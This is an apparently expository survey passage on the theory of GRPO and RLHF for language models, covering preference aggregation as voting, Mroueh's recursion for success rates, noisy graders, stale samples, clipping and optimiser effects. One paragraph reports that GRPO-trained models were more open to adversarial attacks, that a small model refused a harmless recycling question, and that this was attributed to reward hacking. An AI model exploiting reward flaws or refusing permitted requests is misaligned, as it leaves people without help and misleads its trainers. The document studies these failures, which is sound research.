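When the reward measures correctness, all these methods share the same aim, and a different weighting changes only how completely the model reaches it. When the reward measures preferences, people can disagree about what a good answer is, so the method also determines whose view prevails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, generalises this point by treating every preference-learning objective as an implicit voting rule.

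Standard RLHF usually fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer one score and makes the probability of winning a comparison depend on the difference in scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a proof that this amounts to the Borda count, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win in total. In its example, two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red, although blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

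GRPO with pairs can favour either red or blue, depending on where the scores come from. Suppose one randomly chosen person judges both answers in each pair, and the policy starts with all three colours equally likely. Red gains fastest at first, with an expected advantage of 0.27 against 0.13 for blue, because it beats green every time. As green disappears, red loses those wins, and blue overtakes it because blue beats red 60% of the time. With a small enough β, the policy ends up mostly blue. If the scores come instead from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, that model has already combined people's differing preferences into one score per answer. The answer with the higher score wins every pair, so GRPO favours red at any group size.

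A fitted reward model also changes the earlier example with a and b. If people prefer a in 60% of comparisons, the model scores a above b, so standard RLHF favours a as well. RLHF favours b only when its objective is the raw expected reward.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning choose the same answer whenever the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly. They disagree when no single score per answer can explain the comparisons, as when a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Munos and colleagues construct such a cycle from three nearly equal groups of people. RLHF chooses one answer and switches to another after a tiny change in the size of the groups, while the Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time.

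*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) connects this to the strength of people's preferences. It studies several agents that observe one another while each improves a policy according to its own preferences, with a KL penalty. In one example, an agent with a quarter of the influence prefers one answer by 6 points, and two agents who share the remaining influence prefer another by 1 point. If the agents measure answers against a fixed opponent, and the penalty keeps each near the group's current consensus, the strong preference wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If the opponent is also the group's current policy, only probabilities of winning count, and even a certain win is only ½ above an even chance. The majority's mild preference then wins by 0.17 to 0.125.

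GRPO also compares each answer with others from its own policy, but that alone doesn't make it ignore how strong a preference is. It does ignore this with groups of two, but with large groups it keeps the relative sizes of the reward gaps and discards only their overall scale. Group size therefore also affects whether a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with mild ones. Vojnović's theorems don't cover GRPO itself because they assume the exact KL(π‖reference) penalty and have no groups.

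Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when the reward is learned. A learned reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, even when the answers in a group are equally good. GRPO scales those differences up to full-sized advantages, even if they are only noise. The pull towards the reference policy also weakens as the standard deviation shrinks, so it is weakest when the scores carry the least information.

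Experiments with learned rewards are consistent with this concern but don't isolate the cause. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for safety against a learned reward model. After GRPO, 62% of one set of adversarial attacks succeeded, compared with 0% to 37% after methods that trained directly on preference pairs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO refused a harmless question about recycling. Haldar and colleagues attribute such failures to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

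*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by how well it does on average against the rest of its group, separately along three learned dimensions of quality. It standardises each dimension before adding them up. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The method also raises the penalty weight β whenever training drifts towards one dimension, so the gain could come from the richer reward, the separate standardisation or the stronger penalty.

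Two papers object to GRPO's standardisation because it ignores differences between users. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) argues that pooling users with different tastes gives GRPO the wrong baseline and the wrong scale. Only the scale changes the average update, since baselines average out. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) divides by the standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences instead of the current group's. Once that history is long, the divisor barely changes as the policy changes, so the weight of reward relative to the penalty is nearly constant for each kind of user, as in standard RLHF. On a film recommendation task with four options, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%.

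## How far does GRPO raise the success rate when rewards are pass or fail?

In theory, GRPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least e^{2/β}, relative to the reference policy. At β = 0.1 this is a factor of 485 million, enough to make success almost certain on any training prompt that the reference policy solves even occasionally. The bound follows from a recursion that Mroueh derived, which assumes that every round of training fully maximises its objective with the exact KL(π‖π_ref) penalty. In Mroueh's training run at β = 0.1, the average success rate on new questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%.

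### Right answers against wrong ones

Take one prompt, leave out the clip, and let p be the old policy's success probability. With large groups, a correct answer's advantage is √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong answer's is −√(p/(1 − p)). With the importance ratios applied, the objective for one round becomes

√((1 − p)/p) · P_π(correct) − √(p/(1 − p)) · P_π(wrong) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where P_π(correct) and P_π(wrong) are the probabilities that the new policy π answers correctly or wrongly. Mroueh calls this a weighted contrastive loss, because it pulls the policy towards the correct samples and pushes it away from the wrong ones. The two weights depend only on the old policy and stay fixed during the round.

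When the success rate p is 10%, the weights are 3 for correct answers and 0.33 for wrong ones. At 90%, they swap. Mroueh interprets this to mean that GRPO mainly reinforces successes when the policy usually fails, and mainly punishes failures when it usually succeeds.

That describes individual answers, but the split between the two weights has no effect on which policy maximises the objective. Since P_π(wrong) = 1 − P_π(correct), the reward part equals

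P_π(correct)/√(p(1 − p)) − √(p/(1 − p))

and the second term is a constant. Only the sum of the two weights matters, and it is 3.33 at both 10% and 90%. The split could matter with clipping, which stops the push on correct and wrong answers at different points, but Mroueh's analysis leaves clipping out.

### From one round to the next

Each round has the same form as standard RLHF, with the advantage A(o) in place of the reward, so the maximising policy is

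π_n(o) = π_ref(o) · e^{A(o)/β} / Z

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes this kind of solution as a "reward-tilted reference". Every correct answer gets the same factor, so GRPO raises all of them in proportion, and every wrong answer gets another. To find the new success probability, divide the total probability of the correct answers by that of the wrong ones. Z cancels, which leaves

p_n/(1 − p_n) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp( (1/β) · ( √((1 − p)/p) + √(p/(1 − p)) ) )

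The two square roots add up to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Taking logarithms gives Mroueh's recursion, in terms of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds(p_n) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/( β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε) )

Here p_{n−1} is the success probability after the previous round, and training starts from p_0 = p_ref. The small constant ε (0.00001 in Mroueh's plots) keeps the last term finite when the success probability reaches 0 or 1.

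Each round starts again from the reference policy's log-odds of success, rather than building on the gains of the previous round. The old policy affects the next round only through its success probability, which sets the weight on the reward.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, so its log-odds are −1.386. In the first round, √(0.2 · 0.8) = 0.4, so the reward adds 1/0.4 = 2.5 to the reference log-odds. This gives log-odds of 1.114 and a success probability of 0.753. In the second round, the square root is 0.431, so the reward adds only 2.318 to the reference log-odds and the success probability falls to 0.717. It falls again to 0.697 in the third round and eventually settles near 0.681. The success rate falls after the first round because the reward gets less weight when the policy succeeds 75% of the time than when it succeeds 20% of the time.

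### Several limits for one prompt

A limit p* of the recursion has to satisfy

log-odds(p*) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/( β √(p*(1 − p*) + ε) )

For β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, this equation has a third solution near 1, besides 0.681 and 0.935, because the weight on the reward grows as failures become rare. With ε = 0.00001, that weight reaches 316 when there are no failures, far more than the penalty can offset. A success rate that starts at 0.95 rises to 0.961, 0.978 and 0.995, and then to nearly 1.

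Whether the recursion settles at a solution depends on what happens to small deviations. If the policy is a distance d from p*, the next round puts it at about d times the slope of the recursion at p*. Ignoring ε, that slope is

(2p* − 1) / ( 2β √(p*(1 − p*)) )

Deviations shrink if the slope is between −1 and 1. Mroueh turns this into a condition on β:

β > |2p* − 1| / ( 2 √(p*(1 − p*)) )

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.39 at p* = 0.681, so β = 1 is large enough and each round removes about 60% of the remaining distance. At 0.935 it is 1.76, so the recursion moves away from that point. At the solution very close to 1, ε dominates the square root, so the slope is almost zero and the solution is stable.

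Mroueh guarantees convergence from starting points near p* but does not specify how near they must be. The condition on β also applies to one prompt at a time, since p* depends on the prompt. To satisfy it for a whole training set, β must exceed the largest per-prompt bound.

Below 50%, the recursion's slope is negative, so a success probability that is too high in one round is too low in the next. Mroueh found that the recursion fails to converge for β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001. In the first round, the reward adds 6.3 to the log-odds, which raises the success probability from 0.1% to 35%. At 35% the reward adds only 0.42, and the success probability falls to 0.15%. The next values are 14%, 0.18% and 10%, and the sequence eventually alternates between about 0.23% and 5.9%. The equation has a solution at 0.86%, but the slope there is −1.06, so the recursion can't settle on it.

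This oscillation occurs because each round fully maximises its objective while the weight on the reward stays fixed. A trainer that takes small steps, updating the weight as it goes, would settle at 0.86%, because the reward pushes harder than the penalty below that point and less hard above it. For small steps, the stability condition is the same formula without the absolute value, so every resting point below 50% is stable.

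Full maximisation can also change which prompts end up with high success. These are the results of the recursion at β = 1 for four prompts, next to the resting points for small steps:

| Success under π_ref | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Limit | Limit with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 15% |
| 5% | 83.8% | 44.3% | 28.3% | 31% | 31% |
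| 20% | 75.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 68% | 68% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time ends up being solved almost every time, while the one it solves 20% of the time stops at 68%. On the 1% prompt, the first round adds 10 to the log-odds of success, which raises the success rate past the unstable point of about 98.7%.

No real training run would do this, because it would need a group large enough to estimate a 1% success rate well and then an update large enough to raise that rate to 99.6%. With 16 answers per group, the average weight at a 1% success rate is 3.73 instead of 10, and even complete maximisation would raise the success rate to only about 30% in the first round. The last column is a better guide to what a trainer would approach, and there the prompts rank in the expected order.

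### The amplification theorem

Mroueh's main theorem is that if p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1, every limit p* is greater than p_ref. The recursion adds a positive term to the reference policy's log-odds whatever the previous success probability was, so p_n is above p_ref in every round, and so is any limit. The result needs no condition on β, as Omar El Mansouri pointed out to Mroueh. If p_ref is 0, the success probability stays at 0.

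El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, state the result for every round and call it "monotonic improvement", but the improvement is over the reference policy, not the previous round. In the example above, success falls from 75.3% to 71.7% in the second round. In the oscillating case, it falls from 35% to 0.15%, still above the reference policy's 0.1%.

The recursion also gives a minimum for the rise. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the added term is at least 2/β, ignoring the negligible effect of ε. At β = 1 this multiplies the odds by at least 7.4, so the success rate on a prompt solved 20% of the time under π_ref must rise above 64.9%. At β = 0.04, the minimum factor is about 5 · 10²¹.

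A rise in success as such does not distinguish GRPO from other methods. Suppose a policy π* maximises c · p(π) − β D(π), where c is any positive number, p(π) is the success probability, and D is any penalty that is zero at π_ref and positive elsewhere. The reference policy scores c · p_ref, and π* must score at least as much. Rearranging gives

p(π*) ≥ p_ref + β D(π*)/c

Any method that balances pass-or-fail reward against distance from a reference policy will raise the success rate if it finds its optimum. This holds for either direction of the KL divergence, with or without division by the standard deviation.

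GRPO does differ in how far it raises success. Standard RLHF adds exactly 1/β to the log-odds, whereas GRPO adds 1/(β√(p*(1 − p*))), which is at least twice as much. With p_ref = 20%, the limits are:

| β | Standard RLHF | GRPO recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 28.1% |

Unlike standard RLHF, GRPO can also end up at different limits depending on the path that training takes.

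### When the grader makes mistakes

El Mansouri and colleagues extend the recursion to graders that sometimes pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. The observed success rate is then F = a + (1 − a − b)p, and the recursion becomes

log-odds(p_n) = log-odds(p_ref) + (1 − a − b)/( β √(F(1 − F) + ε) )

with F computed from the previous round's p. As long as a + b is below 1, the added term is still positive, so success remains above p_ref. It is also smaller than without noise, so the limit is lower. For β = 1, p_ref = 20%, a = 10% and b = 20%, the limit falls from 68% to 50.5%.

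False positives hurt hard prompts most. At p = 1%, a perfect grader passes few answers, so each pass gets a large advantage. If the grader also passes 10% of wrong answers, most of the answers it passes are wrong, and the added term in the first round falls from 10 to 2.3. The success rate on the 1% prompt in the earlier table then settles at 7%.

At small β, the recursion predicts almost no damage from noisy rewards. With β = 0.1 and the same error rates, the added term at the limit is still 17.5, and a prompt with p_ref = 20% ends up failing about once in ten million attempts. But when El Mansouri and colleagues randomly flipped rewards during GSM8K training, with a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, the final accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B under GRPO fell from 78.4% to 75.7%. Noise also shrinks every update by reducing the expected gap between the advantages of correct and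 wrong answers, so such losses are more likely due to slower learning than to a lower limit.

They estimate the error rates on held-out data and use them to correct the rewards. Correcting the rewards alone can't work in GRPO, because the correction only shifts and rescales them, and standardisation undoes both changes. They therefore also replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that an error-free grader would have produced. With two learned reward models as graders, the full correction raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other.

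Another of their results casts doubt on how much of this gain is real. Correcting only the rewards should leave GRPO's updates unchanged, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If the updates are the same in theory, the drop must come mostly from the randomness of training, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary. This 3.7-point drop is larger than either gain from the full method.

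### A training run on GSM8K

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The run used TRL with β = 0.1, 16 answers per prompt, a learning rate of 0.000005 and ten updates on each batch of samples. After one pass through the training set, the model's average success probability on 1,319 test questions, estimated from 50 samples per question, had risen from 21% to 37.5%.

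That rise is substantial and in the direction the theorem predicts, but its size is far from what the recursion predicts. At β = 0.1, the recursion adds at least 20 to the log-odds, so a question that the starting model answers correctly once in 50 attempts would end up with a failure rate well below one in ten million. If the theory applied directly, the average success rate after training would be close to the share of questions that the starting model had any chance of answering correctly.

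The gap can be roughly estimated by treating all the questions as one prompt whose success rate rises from 21% to 37.5%. The log-odds then rise by 0.81, which the recursion would give at β = 2.5, about 25 times the value in the run.

One reason for the gap is that the recursion describes prompts that the trainer optimises directly, whereas the test questions never appeared in training. Any improvement on them had to come through parameters shared with the training questions. The theory does not model this sharing because it treats the policy for each prompt as a separate choice.

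The trained questions were probably far from their limits too. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, and the run handled 28 at a time, so one pass took about 270 batches. Each question got one group of answers and ten small updates, whereas the recursion takes several rounds to reach the limit and finds the exact optimum in each. Training sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so many groups must have been all correct or all wrong. Such groups contribute nothing to the reward part of the update.

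Mroueh also plotted the success rate during training for a few randomly chosen test questions. Some questions quickly reached 100%, some fluctuated, and those with no initial successes barely changed. Mroueh compares the fluctuations to the oscillating case of the recursion. But the recursion oscillates only if its limit is below 50%, which at β = 0.1 requires an initial success rate below about two in a billion. Noise in training, interference between questions, and updates based on old samples are more plausible causes.

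Mroueh also measures the average distance between each test question's success rate and its predicted limit. It shrinks during training and then levels off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. This measure adds little information beyond the success rates themselves. At β = 0.1 the predicted limit is almost exactly 1 for every question with any initial successes, so the distance for those questions is essentially the failure rate, and any method that raised success would shrink it. A stronger test would measure success on the training prompts and use a larger β, at which the recursion predicts different limits for different questions.

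### Policies that miss the exact optimum

Mroueh proves a theorem for real training, in which each round only approximately reaches its optimum. It compares the actual policy with the one that exact optimisation would produce. The gap between them is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of answers. The theorem assumes that this distance grows by at most δ_n in round n and that the δ_n sum to δ* < 1. If the success probability under exact optimisation converges to p*, the actual success probability ends up within 2δ* of p*.

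For example, with a total error of 0.05, the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the limit. The factor of 2 isn't needed because the correct answers are one such set, so the gap is at most δ*.

The assumption is demanding because the total error is finite only if errors shrink from round to round. With a steady error of 0.01 per round, 2δ* passes 1 after 50 rounds, and the bound then allows any success rate. The assumption also lets errors add up but not multiply. That is reasonable near a stable limit, such as 0.681 in the earlier example, where the recursion shrinks a deviation by 60% each round. Near the unstable point at 0.935, a deviation grows by a factor of 1.76 each round, so a policy at 93% ends up at 68%, while one at 94% rises to nearly 100%.

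### When the reference policy moves

All the limits so far assume that the penalty always refers to the same π_ref. If it refers to the previous round's policy instead, each round builds on the last. Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, gives the optimum for this type of update, in which the answers come from the same policy that the penalty refers to. It is that policy times e^{A/β}, normalised. Repeating the earlier derivation, with the previous policy in place of π_ref, gives

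log-odds(p_n) = log-odds(p_{n−1}) + 1/( β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε) )

When each round uses the previous policy as the reference, the success rate rises and its log-odds grow by at least 2/β every round. For any β, the success rate approaches 100% on prompts where it starts above zero. With β = 5 and p_ref = 20%, it reaches 29%, 39%, 49% and 59% in the first four rounds and 98% after ten. With a fixed reference policy, it stops rising at 28%.

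These steps are nearly even because of the arc that Okonkwo and colleagues use to describe GRPO's transform. When β is large enough for the steps to be small, the success probability p changes by about √(p(1 − p))/β per round, so the angle ψ = arcsin(√p) changes at a constant speed of 1/(2β). Going from 20% to certainty requires ψ to increase by 1.107, which takes 11 rounds at β = 5. The penalty weight β therefore determines how long training takes but not where it ends.

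GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* described it lies between these two cases. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* that it trains in stages and replaces the reference policy with the latest model after each one. They suggest that the fixed-point analysis explains this design. Within a stage, the success rate rises towards a limit, and refreshing the reference policy lets it rise again.

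The recursion supports this explanation. If each stage runs until it reaches its limit, a model with p_ref = 20% and β = 5 has success rates of 28%, 37%, 47%, 57% and 67% after the first five stages. With β = 1, the success rate is 68% after the first stage and nearly 100% after the second. *DeepSeek-R1* also refreshed its reference policy during training, so a limit calculated from its starting model does not apply to the whole run.

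The 2026 ICML version of Mroueh's paper also compares GRPO variants that stay close to the original model with variants that mainly follow the most recent one.

Mroueh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement from one update, for rewards between 0 and 1. Let J be a policy's mean reward, π_k the current policy, σ the standard deviation of its rewards and TV the total variation distance. Leaving out the smoothing constant, the bound is

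J(π) − J(π_k) ≥ ( J(π) − J(π_k) )/σ − 2 · ((1 − σ)/σ) · TV(π, π_k)

El Mansouri and colleagues argue from this bound that maximising its right-hand side must improve the policy. The bound is correct but can't establish that, because its right-hand side is never positive. The gain in mean reward is at most TV(π, π_k), so the right-hand side is at most TV(π, π_k) · (2σ − 1)/σ. This is zero or negative because rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½. Suppose a prompt has a 20% success rate, so that σ is 0.4, and an update moves a tenth of the total probability from wrong answers to correct ones. The true gain is 0.1, but the bound guarantees only that the change is at least 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero when the policy doesn't change.

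## Do these results hold for GRPO as it is run in practice?

The results hold approximately, as long as the policy changes little between batches of samples. The derivations describe GRPO's average first update on fresh answers, with every token weighted equally. Training runs often make several updates per batch, clip the importance ratios, estimate each gradient from a small group and pass it through an adaptive optimiser. These differences mostly affect the speed and noise of training. The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, and this changes which answers the updates favour.

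### What stale samples estimate

From the second update on a batch, the current policy differs from the one that produced the answers. GRPO's importance ratios correct only part of this mismatch because implementations compute them token by token. The ratio for a token accounts for how often the current policy would choose that token, but the text before and after it still comes from the old policy. Without clipping, the average update is

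Σ_t E_{prefix ~ π_old}[ Σ_a Q_old(prefix, a) ∇π_θ(a | prefix) ]

where Q_old(prefix, a) is the average advantage of the old policy's answers that continue the prefix with token a.

Suppose an answer can open with method A or method B. Under the old policy, answers that open with A are right 20% of the time and those that open with B are right 50% of the time. If the first few updates on a batch raise the success rate after A to 60%, A becomes the better opening. But the next update on the same batch makes A less likely, because it uses the stored answers, in which A fails 80% of the time. Correcting this requires sampling new answers from the updated policy.

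Using one ratio for the whole answer would remove the bias, but that ratio is the product of all the token ratios and can become extremely large. Zhou and colleagues prove that the squared bias from token-level ratios is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate times the number of updates per batch.

### The policy-improvement bound

Mroueh and colleagues study whether answers from an older policy can still improve the current one. Let π_k be the current policy, α the policy that supplied the answers, σ the standard deviation of rewards under α, and L_α(π) the expected advantage of a new policy π, measured against α's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and without the smoothing constant, they prove

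J(π) − J(π_k) ≥ L_α(π) − 2 · ((1 − σ)/σ) · TV(π, α) − 2 · TV(π_k, α)

Setting α = π_k gives the on-policy bound from the previous section. The last term is the penalty for staleness, which grows as the sampling policy α falls further behind π_k.

The factor (1 − σ)/σ is 1 for a prompt that the sampling policy solves half the time, 3.6 at a success rate of 5% and 9.1 at 1%. It is infinite if the policy always succeeds or always fails. The corresponding bounds for PPO have fixed constants instead. Mroueh and colleagues conclude that training should skip groups in which every answer got the same reward, as DAPO does.

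The bound does not establish that skipping uniform groups helps, because its right-hand side is never positive, for the same reason as in the on-policy version. The exploding factor also never enters the update, since the advantages in a uniform group are zero. But skipping these groups does matter when the KL penalty is on. Their version drops the penalty along with the reward term, so prompts with uniform groups no longer pull the policy back towards the reference policy.

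Mroueh and colleagues compared four settings on GSM8K, with the same half-billion-parameter model as in Mroueh's earlier test, β = 0.1 and 16 answers per prompt:

| Setting | Updates per batch | Sampling policy refreshed | Success on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 1 | Every update | 45% at best, unstable |
| Fresh samples, uniform groups skipped | 1 | Every update | 50% |
| Stale sampling policy | 1 | Every 10 updates | 50% |
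| Reused samples | 10 | Every batch | Slower progress in one pass |

The standard deviation over three random seeds ranged from 0.3 to 3 percentage points, so the 5-point gains are probably real but not large. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 makes uniform groups common, which would increase the effect of skipping them. The last setting ran for only one pass through the data because it takes ten times as long.

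Stale sampling made little difference to quality on larger models. Mroueh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from *DeepSeek-R1*. Averaged over checkpoints, it scored 30.2% on AIME 2024 with fresh samples and 30.5% with a sampling policy refreshed every ten updates. On MATH-500, the scores were 85.2% and 84.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the same training reward either way, and stale sampling made training 1.35 times as fast because the trainer copied weights to the sampling servers less often.

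These runs show that a lag of ten small updates is harmless, a much weaker claim than the theorem's. Longer lags can cause oscillations, as in the simulations of Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues described earlier.

### What clipping leaves out

Clipping does not limit the probability ratio for tokens in a wrong answer when those tokens have become more likely. Pang, Luo and Jin (2025), in *TIC-GRPO*, identify this as a source of noise. If such a token is now five times as likely as when the old policy sampled it, its gradient is multiplied by five. The gradient still correctly pushes the token's probability down, but a few such tokens can dominate an update.

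Pang and colleagues' method, TIC-GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer and caps it at 1 + ε whatever the sign of the advantage. For answers of at most T tokens, they prove that the worst-case variance of one answer's contribution is T times smaller with whole-answer ratios than with token-level ratios under the same cap. Under the policy that generates them, the directions of successive tokens are uncorrelated, so their squares add up but the cross terms average to zero. Token-level ratios lose this cancellation because they leave the rest of the answer distributed as under the old policy. In training runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, TIC-GRPO improved scores on four mathematics and coding benchmarks.

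Capping the ratios also biases the updates. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this effect for systems that generate answers and update the model in parallel. It bounds the average squared gradient over N updates by the sum of three terms: one that shrinks as N grows, one proportional to the average squared size of the updates, and one proportional to their squared bias. Large ratios increase the second term, and capping them limits that increase but adds to the third. Standard GRPO lacks the paper's guarantee on the second term because it leaves ratios uncapped for wrong answers.

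To reduce the bias, He and colleagues cap the average ratio of a group rather than each answer's ratio. Suppose a group of eight answers has one with a ratio of 3 and seven with a ratio of 0.6, for an average of 0.9. With a threshold of 1.2, capping each answer cuts the 3 to 1.2, while the group rule changes nothing. The average ratio over many samples from the old policy is exactly 1, so for fixed policies the group cap applies less and less often as groups grow. Capping each answer introduces a bias that can persist at any group size. In their experiments with delayed samples, the group rule performed best among the methods that trained stably.

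The two convergence analyses do not show what happens to the arcsine objective, because both leave out the division by the standard deviation and use the mean reward as the objective. Simulations by Gao, Shi and colleagues give more direct evidence about the resting points. Clipping did not move them, but heavy reuse of each batch did.

### Noise from small groups

The derivations also replace each noisy gradient with its average. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the objective they derive as the one that noisy updates approximate, and leave the effects of finite samples to later work. Zhou and colleagues study that noise, starting with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Its gradient on one prompt is an average over all pairs of answers in the group:

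(2/(G(G − 1))) Σ_{i<j} ½ (r_i − r_j)(d_i − d_j)

where d_i is the direction that makes answer i more likely. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A pair with one right and one wrong answer contributes half the difference between their directions. In a group of eight with two correct answers, 12 of the 28 pairs are mixed.

Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic, and Hoeffding worked out its variance in 1948. Zhou and colleagues use his result to compare GRPO with an oracle algorithm, which subtracts the true expected reward V of the prompt instead of the group's mean reward r̄. The two gradients are related by

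GRPO gradient = (G/(G − 1)) · ( oracle gradient − (r̄ − V) · d̄ )

where d̄ is the average direction of the answers. Both r̄ − V and d̄ average to zero and have errors of order 1/√G, so their product is of order 1/G. The oracle's own error is of order 1/√G, which dominates for large groups. GRPO therefore has almost the same error as the oracle without needing a second network to predict V.

Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a half-billion-parameter model. GRPO's error was close to the oracle's with eight answers per question and nearly identical with 32 or 64. The gradient without a baseline had the largest error in every case.

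The oracle uses the policy's probability of solving each prompt, but not its chance of success from a half-finished answer. PPO's second network estimates that chance at every token, so the theorem that GRPO matches the oracle doesn't show that it matches PPO with a perfect network. The oracle can also be very noisy. On a prompt with a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and these groups provide little training signal even with the oracle.

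Such groups are common in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of prompts produced only wrong answers in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its method keeps sampling on these prompts until an answer is correct or the budget runs out, and trains on fewer answers overall. It cut training compute by about 48% and matched or improved on GRPO's accuracy. But it also gives hard prompts more samples, and the objective depends partly on the sampling rule, so the arcsine no longer describes the objective.

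Dropping uniform groups leaves a biased sample. At a success rate of 5%, the mixed groups of eight contain 14.9% correct answers on average, so a correct answer looks less unusual than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats this bias as an intrinsic limitation of group-relative training and corrects for it by reweighting according to difficulty. The paper doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who include uniform groups in their average with a value of zero.

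### How far the convergence theorem reaches

Zhou and colleagues extend the analysis to whole training runs. They prove that the learned policy approaches the best possible one, and that with large groups its remaining shortfall has the same distribution as the oracle's. The proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the shortfall, for some positive constant μ, so the gradient cannot be small where the policy is far from optimal.

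This condition nearly fails on prompts that the model almost never solves. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of success on a prompt and the success rate is one in a million. The shortfall is almost 1, but the squared gradient is only about 10⁻¹², so μ can be at most 5 · 10⁻¹³. The convergence guarantee still holds, but it is useless because its bound on the number of training steps is enormous.

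The appendix of the paper adds the division by the standard deviation, token-level ratios and the KL penalty. With the division, the gradient is a U-statistic only in the limit of large groups. For pass-or-fail rewards, and success rates bounded away from 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues conclude that training maximises

E_q[ 2 arcsin(√p(q)) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Two details conflict with the earlier derivations. First, Zhou and colleagues hold the group size fixed, but GRPO then maximises the finite-group transform, which for pairs is p. Bay and Yearick computed the extra updates that a small group misses, and these do not disappear with longer training. Second, the standard KL penalty in the loss has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), not of KL(π‖π_ref). The formula therefore describes the reward term well for large groups, but not the penalty.

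### Choosing the group size

The noise analysis gives a rule for choosing G. With B prompts per batch and G answers each, Zhou and colleagues show that the error bound depends on

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

The first term comes from differences between prompts, the second from the oracle's noise, and the third from the extra noise of estimating the baseline. For a fixed budget of N = BG answers, the sum is (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/N, which is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁). The best group size depends on the model and the data but not on the budget.

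The experiments only weakly support this. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and 1,024 answers per update, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences over five runs were not statistically significant. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 answers per update and 128 with 4,096. Each of these settings was run only once, and all 18 accuracies lie between 74.9% and 78.2%.

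The rule also accounts only for the effect of group size on noise. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, changing G also changes the objective, so a larger group can give a different result even if noise is negligible.

### What AdamW does to the gradient

The derivations assume that each update moves the parameters along the gradient. Most training runs instead use AdamW, which divides a running average of each parameter's past gradients (the momentum) by the square root of a running average of their squares. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) works out two consequences of this for GRPO and its variants.

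Without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant has almost no effect, because the constant cancels in AdamW's division. GRPO's standardisation already removes the constant, but many variants omit this step. If all prompts always had the same success rate, dividing by the standard deviation would multiply every gradient by the same factor, and AdamW would largely cancel it. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore matter only through the differences in weight it creates between prompts or between stages of training.

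With a KL penalty, the cancellation fails for variants that don't standardise rewards, because scaling the rewards then changes the effective strength of the penalty. The result also requires AdamW's stabilising constant to be negligible. PyTorch sets it to 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which can be comparable to small gradients.

AdamW also affects clipping. When an answer's ratio reaches the limit, its gradient becomes zero, but AdamW's momentum keeps moving the parameters in the same direction. If every gradient became zero at once, with decay rates of 0.9 for the momentum and 0.95 for the squared gradients, the next step would still be 92% as large as the last one before clipping, and the fifth would be about two thirds as large. With PyTorch's default decay rate of 0.999 for the squared gradients, these figures are 90% and 59%.

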